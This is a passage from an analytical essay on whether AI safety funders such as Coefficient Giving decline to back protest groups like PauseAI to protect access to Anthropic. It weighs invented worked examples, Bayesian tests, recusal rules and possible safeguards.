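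The laboratory studies, by contrast, show that a tie can distort the judgement of someone who is trying to be impartial. Together with the histories, they make two seemingly innocent explanations for a refusal plausible: an unnoticed bias and an ordinary preference for moderates. But they describe averages over many people and decisions, so they can't show that a tie caused any particular refusal. They also can't distinguish between the two explanations when a funder has both a tie and a preference for moderates.

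The comparison with civil rights also fails because that movement had protesters before it had much foundation money, so donors were joining something others had built and choosing among its groups. Campos and Schiff describe AI safety as an elite-led project, closer to the nuclear safety community than to a mass movement. AI safety's donors were among its founders, so a street campaign had to win over people who already had their own strategy.

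## How to tell protecting access from strategic judgement

A funder that turns down a protest group to protect its access to Anthropic may want that access for its mission, for its staff's own benefit, or for both. The applicant would get much the same rejection email in each case.

Access to AI companies can serve a safety funder's mission. Smith reports that Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025. Redwood could hardly have analysed the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 without OpenAI's cooperation. METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts substantial free use of their models for its tests, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* (2026). In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to check safety practices and report incidents. If companies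 adopt this proposal, a funder whose grantees supply the evaluators will have more to lose by angering a company than it had in 2023.

The same access also benefits people personally, through status, inside news and perhaps a future job offer. Holly Elmore described losing this kind of standing in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. She wrote that after she had spent a decade as an organiser in effective altruism, pursuing PauseAI forced her to quit her job and eventually "give up all the comforts of a community I loved". A grantmaker who approved one protest grant would lose far less, but might still fear losing some standing.

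To separate the two kinds of value, a funder can imagine the access going to an equally capable team it doesn't fund. If OpenAI had called in another good team, the public would have learned about as much from the investigation, so the mission would have lost little. Redwood and its funder would have lost prestige, contacts and the pleasure of being needed. Whatever would be lost in such a swap is private value. Real funders will struggle to do this exercise honestly, because they usually believe that nobody else would do the work as well. Alexander Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy, so he might say that there was no other such team, and he might be right.

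### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a protest group's work would do 10 units of good. Access to AI companies is worth 40 units to the funder's mission, and funding the protest has a 30 per cent chance of ending that access. The expected loss is 30 per cent of 40, or 12 units. A neutral funder would decline because this loss is greater than the 10 units of good from the protest group's work.

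Suppose another funder has the same information, but its staff also value the access privately at 20. Their expected loss is 30 per cent of 60, or 18, which is more than 10, so they decline too. Their private interest is real, but it does not change the decision.

The neutral funder funds a protest when it is worth more than the mission value of access multiplied by the chance of losing that access. The conflicted funder adds the private value of access to the mission value before multiplying, so the two disagree only about protests worth between 12 and 18.

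| Value of the protest | Neutral funder | Conflicted funder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Declines | Declines |
| 15 | Pays | Declines |
| 20 | Pays | Pays |

If proposals were spread evenly from 0 to 40, the two funders would disagree on 15 per cent of them, and an outsider could learn something only from those cases.

The example leaves out the cost of the grant and the other uses of the money. It also treats access as something a funder either keeps or loses, when an annoyed company would more likely just take longer to return calls.

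It also treats the 30 per cent as a known fact, and a bias would probably be hardest to see there. Suppose a funder puts no private value on access. If the true risk is 20 per cent, its expected loss is 8 and it should fund a protest worth 10. But if friendships with company staff lead it to estimate the risk at 30 per cent, it will decline, and its written reasoning will look like a neutral funder's. In a study by Moore and colleagues, agents valuing a fictional company made a similar error while trying to be impartial.

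No one seems to have published an estimate of the real risk. Funders don't test models themselves, so they must mostly fear that a company would punish a grantee such as Redwood for a different grant by the same donor. Dustin Moskovitz's $480,000 for PauseAI Global is public, so outsiders can check how AI companies respond. If the companies go on working with Coefficient Giving's grantees as before, 30 per cent was probably too high, at least for a grant that other people chose.

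### How little one refusal proves

Suppose, again with invented rates, that 80 per cent of neutral funders and 95 per cent of conflicted funders would refuse a particular protest group. If an observer thought a funder equally likely to be neutral or conflicted, and then learned that it had refused the group, they should raise the chance that it is conflicted from 50 per cent to 95 ÷ (95 + 80), or about 54 per cent.

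Even if each further refusal were independent evidence, the observer would need eleven of them to get past 86 per cent. But a single funder's refusals are not independent, because the same people apply the same opinion each time.

Opposing protest at Anthropic but not at its rivals would be much stronger evidence that a funder was conflicted than a plain refusal to back protest. If 30 per cent of conflicted funders and 5 per cent of neutral ones behaved this way, seeing it once would raise a 50 per cent suspicion that the funder was conflicted to 30 ÷ (30 + 5), or about 86 per cent. The increase is large because conflicted funders would be six times as likely as neutral ones to behave this way, compared with less than 1.2 times as likely to give a plain refusal. But someone who began with a 10 per cent suspicion would end at 40 per cent and should still think the funder was probably neutral.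 Because 70 per cent of conflicted funders would not show the pattern, failing to find it should lower a 50 per cent suspicion only to about 42 per cent.

A good test is therefore based on behaviour that would usually differ between neutral and conflicted funders. The six candidate tests below are all imperfect.

### Equal treatment of companies

A funder should judge a protest by what the target company did, whichever company it is. To check this, an outsider would need to compare the funder's decisions on two similar proposals, one aimed at Anthropic and one at a rival. Nobody seems to have published such a pair. Coefficient Giving has announced no grant for protest at any AI company, so its announced grants don't show unequal treatment. The claim that after late 2023 its staff minded criticism of OpenAI less than criticism of Anthropic comes from one critic.

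A funder not influenced by a conflict of interest could still back a protest against one AI company but not another, because the companies differ. One commenter who was unsure about PauseAI approved of its protest against Meta's open release of AI models, where demonstrators gave employees copies of a paper from GovAI, a research centre. Anthropic does not release its models openly, so a person could support a protest at Meta but not at Anthropic for reasons unrelated to who owns shares in either.

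Access to one company may also be worth more than access to another. In the worked example, suppose access to Anthropic is worth 40, access to a rival is worth 10, and a protest carries the same 30 per cent risk of losing access at either company. A neutral funder would then back a protest at Anthropic only if it were worth more than 12, but would back one at the rival if it were worth more than 3. It would therefore fund a protest worth 10 at the rival but not at Anthropic. If reasons like these led 15 per cent of neutral funders to show the pattern, rather than 5 per cent, seeing it would raise a 50 per cent suspicion only to about 67 per cent.

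### Reasons written down beforehand

A funder cannot have invented a reason to reject an applicant if it wrote the reason down before the applicant appeared. Funders have more evidence of this kind than their critics usually acknowledge. Open Philanthropy published its case for getting close to a leading AI developer in 2017, six years before PauseAI existed. Karnofsky published his fear of a badly designed pause in October 2023, the same year as Elmore's talks, though it is unclear which came first.

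Neither document set out what staff would want to see from a protest group. No written assessment of Elmore's proposal has become public, and there may never have been one. Luke Muehlhauser has said that a refusal "says nothing about why we declined to fund them". Oliver Habryka pointed out that Open Philanthropy's staff would consider whether any donor was likely to fund a proposal before deciding whether to evaluate it. On that account, many ideas never get an assessment that would contain reasons, and a programme officer who moves on after an exploratory call isn't hiding any.

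Reasons that predate an application can also be biased. Habryka expected Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness estimates to be least reliable where Good Ventures had strong opinions connected with its reputation, because staff needed to stay aligned with their main donor and long disagreements would drive the two apart. An estimate formed under that pressure could reflect the donor's preferences even if it was made years before the application.

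So it would be more useful to check whether the funder's reasons fit its other decisions. A funder that fears a partial pause, in which one country stops and the others carry on, should look more favourably on a campaign for a binding international treaty, which PauseAI Global wants, than on a campaign for a national moratorium. If it cited partial pauses and then refused both campaigns, it would owe the applicants a further reason. That reason might be a good one, such as doubt that anyone could get a treaty signed.

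### Conditions that would change the decision

A funder that considers protest premature should be able to name what would change its mind, such as a certain level of public support or a serious accident. Karnofsky came closest in 2023, when he wrote that he would probably welcome an American moratorium if it had broad public support. But that was a condition for accepting a law, and no large funder appears to have published conditions for funding protest.

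Several plausible conditions came much closer to being met in 2026. In October the blogger thezvi collected signs of a shift in opinion in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The pollster David Shor had found that 64 per cent of American voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. The importance they gave AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Another poll reportedly found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Nate Soares of MIRI, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, arranged to see one member of Congress and ended up answering urgent questions from about six. Thezvi chose these examples and wants AI to slow down, but doubted that the shift was quite as large as it looked.

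Moskovitz's money reached PauseAI Global the same year. But SFF's recommenders assessed the applicants, so nobody can tell how much was due to the new public mood and how much to new people choosing the grants. Coefficient Giving was spending much faster than in 2025 but announced no protest grant of its own.

In October 2025, Good Ventures agreed to reconsider some work it had dropped, which is a precedent for reopening a closed subject. In a comment under *An update from Good Ventures*, staff said they hoped to develop "clearer parameters" for what Good Ventures would support and to share them. Those parameters could include the conditions under which it would support protest.

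A funder that still declines to back protest after its condition for reconsidering is met is not necessarily protecting its access, because events that make protest look more promising can also make it less necessary. If most voters already want AI companies to slow down, another rally changes fewer minds, and the money may do more good in drafting a law. The attack on Sam Altman's home also made backlash easier to imagine. A funder that promised in 2023 to reconsider once most voters supported a pause could still decline in good faith in 2026, as long as it explained what else had changed.

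### What happened when a tie began or ended

If a funder's ties drive its decisions, those decisions should change when the ties do. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic, partly to end the ambiguity about his role in Open Philanthropy's grants. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he also wrote that nearly everything he advocated would, if it had any effect, lower the value of the equity he was exposed to. Open Philanthropy has no known protest grants from before or after his departure, so his leaving evidently did not remove whatever was preventing them.

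Protos, citing Forbes, reports that Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake to a non-profit in early 2025. Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company, which would be worth up to $12 billion at the November 2026 valuation of $1.5 trillion. "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit," Moskovitz said. It is unclear which non-profit holds the shares. Berger wrote that they had not gone to Coefficient Giving, and the latest tax filing for Good Ventures groups private investments together without naming Anthropic.

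His money reached PauseAI Global only after he had given up any profit on the shares, which a critic could find suspicious. But so much else had changed by 2026 that the timing fits both explanations.

This test could mislead in either direction. People keep their opinions after a tie ends, so an unchanged strategy proves little. A new tie can also follow from a change of mind that would have affected the grants anyway. For example, someone who comes to trust Anthropic might stop funding its critics and later apply for a job there.

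The best evidence would be a dated list of a funder's decisions, including refusals, from before and after it formed a tie to an AI company. No such list could exist for protest and Anthropic, because Anthropic is older than every AI protest group discussed here, and its investors already held their shares when the first of these groups asked for money. Muehlhauser's seat on the Anthropic board might allow a smaller comparison if he published when he joined and left, and how his team handled campaigners before, during and after his time there.

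### Recusal

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, in the version online in June 2026, requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of their relationships and financial interests and update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and sources of financial support. The legal team then recommends a remedy, such as telling the other people approving the grant about the conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer, or removing the investigator from the grant. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and managers may treat a failure to disclose as a performance problem.

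These rules are sensible, but they seem designed for people who might favour an applicant. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* from 2025 gave examples such as a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, or one who investigates a grant to a friend. A grantmaker whose husband works for the company that an applicant wants to picket might instead be biased against the applicant. The general duty to report "any other interests" ought to cover this, but she might not think of it when filling in a form about her grantees. The list also includes former employers but not companies where staff hope to work.

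The rules apply to staff, and the published summary contains none for donors. Moskovitz has said that he would happily leave Open Philanthropy's board, or enlarge it to dilute his vote, which he described as non-controlling. He hoped that more donors would give the organisation real independence, since his apparent power came from it having nobody else to ask for money. "But I do want agency over our grants," he added. That is a reasonable thing for a donor to want, but it means that his offer to step back from governing the organisation did not extend to how the money is spent.

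Coefficient Giving does not promise to publish recusals, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone with a tie to Anthropic recused themselves from a decision about protest.

Karnofsky once thought his marriage might keep him out of work on AI safety standards altogether. He also argued that AI companies' own employees, whose conflict was more direct than his, would have to contribute to the standards, so a conflict couldn't exclude people from the conversation. But he was talking about giving advice, and recusal usually applies to making the decision. He could have told Open Philanthropy everything he knew about pauses and left the vote to others.

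Recusal can cause problems in a field where most people know each other. The Long-Term Future Fund required full recusal for only a few conflicts, such as a romantic relationship within the past year, and relied on openness about the rest. One concern in the discussion of its rules was that, under strict recusal, the remaining members would have to take the recused person's word that a grant was good or pass up the best opportunities. An anonymous poster replied that the fund had to manage conflicts in a way that avoided this, and noted that it had no procedure for several members recusing themselves at once. An AI safety funder could soon face that situation if it treated friendships with Anthropic staff as grounds for recusal. An honest funder might therefore keep a conflicted grantmaker on a case because nobody else was available.

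Losing knowledge of the applicant is a weaker excuse for avoiding recusal on protest grants than on research grants. The Long-Term Future Fund was worried about losing the person who knew the applicant best. A grantmaker married to an Anthropic employee knows the target of the protest rather than the applicant, so her colleagues can assess PauseAI US well without her.

### Paying through an independent intermediary

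A funder that fears losing access can let someone else spend its money, as Moskovitz did through SFF in 2026. If this cuts the chance of losing access in the worked example from 30 to 5 per cent, the neutral funder's expected loss falls to 2 and the conflicted funder's to 3. Both should then fund a protest worth 10.

We therefore can't tell those two apart by whether a funder is willing to use an intermediary. But a funder that thinks protest worthless or harmful would refuse even through an intermediary. A donor who will pay through SFF but not directly must think that the protest has some value and that being seen to choose it has some drawback, which need not involve access. Moskovitz has said that he favours other people funding what he won't, because that shares out the work of deciding, persuading and defending.

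He has not said whether he could have excluded particular groups from his 2026 grants, or whether he knew before the money went out that PauseAI Global was on the list. The public record of Jaan Tallinn's grants is less complete. Tallinn has said that about half of his giving does not appear on SFF's page, so he may have funded more protest than is publicly known, or none.

What can be inferred from a funder's use of an intermediary also depends on who runs it. One participant in a discussion of protest funding accepted that Tallinn appoints other people to choose what to fund because he invests in AI companies, but thought those people might be more biased towards the industry than they realised.

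A donor could also refuse this route for honourable reasons. Moskovitz's remark about agency suggests that he feels answerable for what his money does, whoever distributes it. A donor who feels this way might decline to fund, even indirectly, a campaign he couldn't personally defend.

### Safeguards and what they would cost

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Whenever Coefficient Giving turned down a group that campaigns against AI companies, it could record who decided, which ties they had declared, whether anyone had recused themselves, and a paragraph of reasons. An outside reviewer with no AI shares could read the file once a year and publish a page of findings. This would take perhaps a few hours per case, and staff would lose some privacy. Privacy was also the objection to publishing staff relationships in 2017, but Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* allowed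 publication when it would help others, and a confidential review would require much less disclosure than full publication. The reviewer should be able to demand a second opinion on a refusal, because in the coin-jar experiments disclosure alone made advice worse.

Coefficient Giving could also change its staff rules to require grantmakers to list their interests in any company that an applicant is campaigning against, and to report job discussions with AI companies. Some people would find the second requirement intrusive, and a few might decline to work there. Grantmakers would also have to decide when an informal conversation counts as a job discussion.

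Publishing conditions for funding protest would help applicants as much as critics, but it would also limit the funder's discretion. Groups would tailor their plans to the conditions, and the funder would have to explain publicly each time it judged that meeting them was not enough. The funder would probably lose little by publishing a short list and explicitly reserving the right to depart from it in writing.

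A more ambitious option is for a donor to set aside a fixed sum for campaigns against AI companies and let a panel spend it, with members who own no AI shares and have agreed not to work for the companies for some years. The sum could be small. The *AI safety funder bulletin* expected Coefficient Giving to spend $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, and a fifth of 1 per cent of that is $2 million, more than all the known protest grants with published amounts. The donor would have to accept that the panel would sometimes fund things that embarrassed him. If the sum were much larger, groups that came to depend on the panel might shape their demands to suit it, as the NAACP did when it took the Garland Fund's money. Panel members without any ties to the companies would also know less about AI than the people they replaced.

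More donors would help, as Moskovitz hopes, but only if their interests differ from his. The largest group of prospective new donors works at Anthropic. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. Donors who got rich outside AI could reduce those risks, but they would need advice on where to give, and most experienced advisers already work with the current funders.

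Investors could act before a conflict of interest arises. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, gave up a fortune by declining to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans and partly because he expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about it. A critic suggested that Tallinn could still invest in a company but publish his worries about it first. Engineers deciding whether to work there could read them, and the company would find it harder to forget them. But founders with plenty of other offers might turn such an investor away, leaving him with neither shares nor influence.

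Anthropic and OpenAI could also promise publicly never to penalise evaluators because their donors fund protests. If the promise cut the risk in the worked example from 30 to 10 per cent, the neutral funder would expect to lose 4 and the conflicted funder 6, so both would fund a protest worth 10. The promise would fit naturally into Amodei's plan for evaluators inside the companies. The companies would give up a quiet means of pressure that they may never have used. Outsiders would find a breach very hard to prove, because a company that dropped an evaluator could always say that it had chosen a better one.
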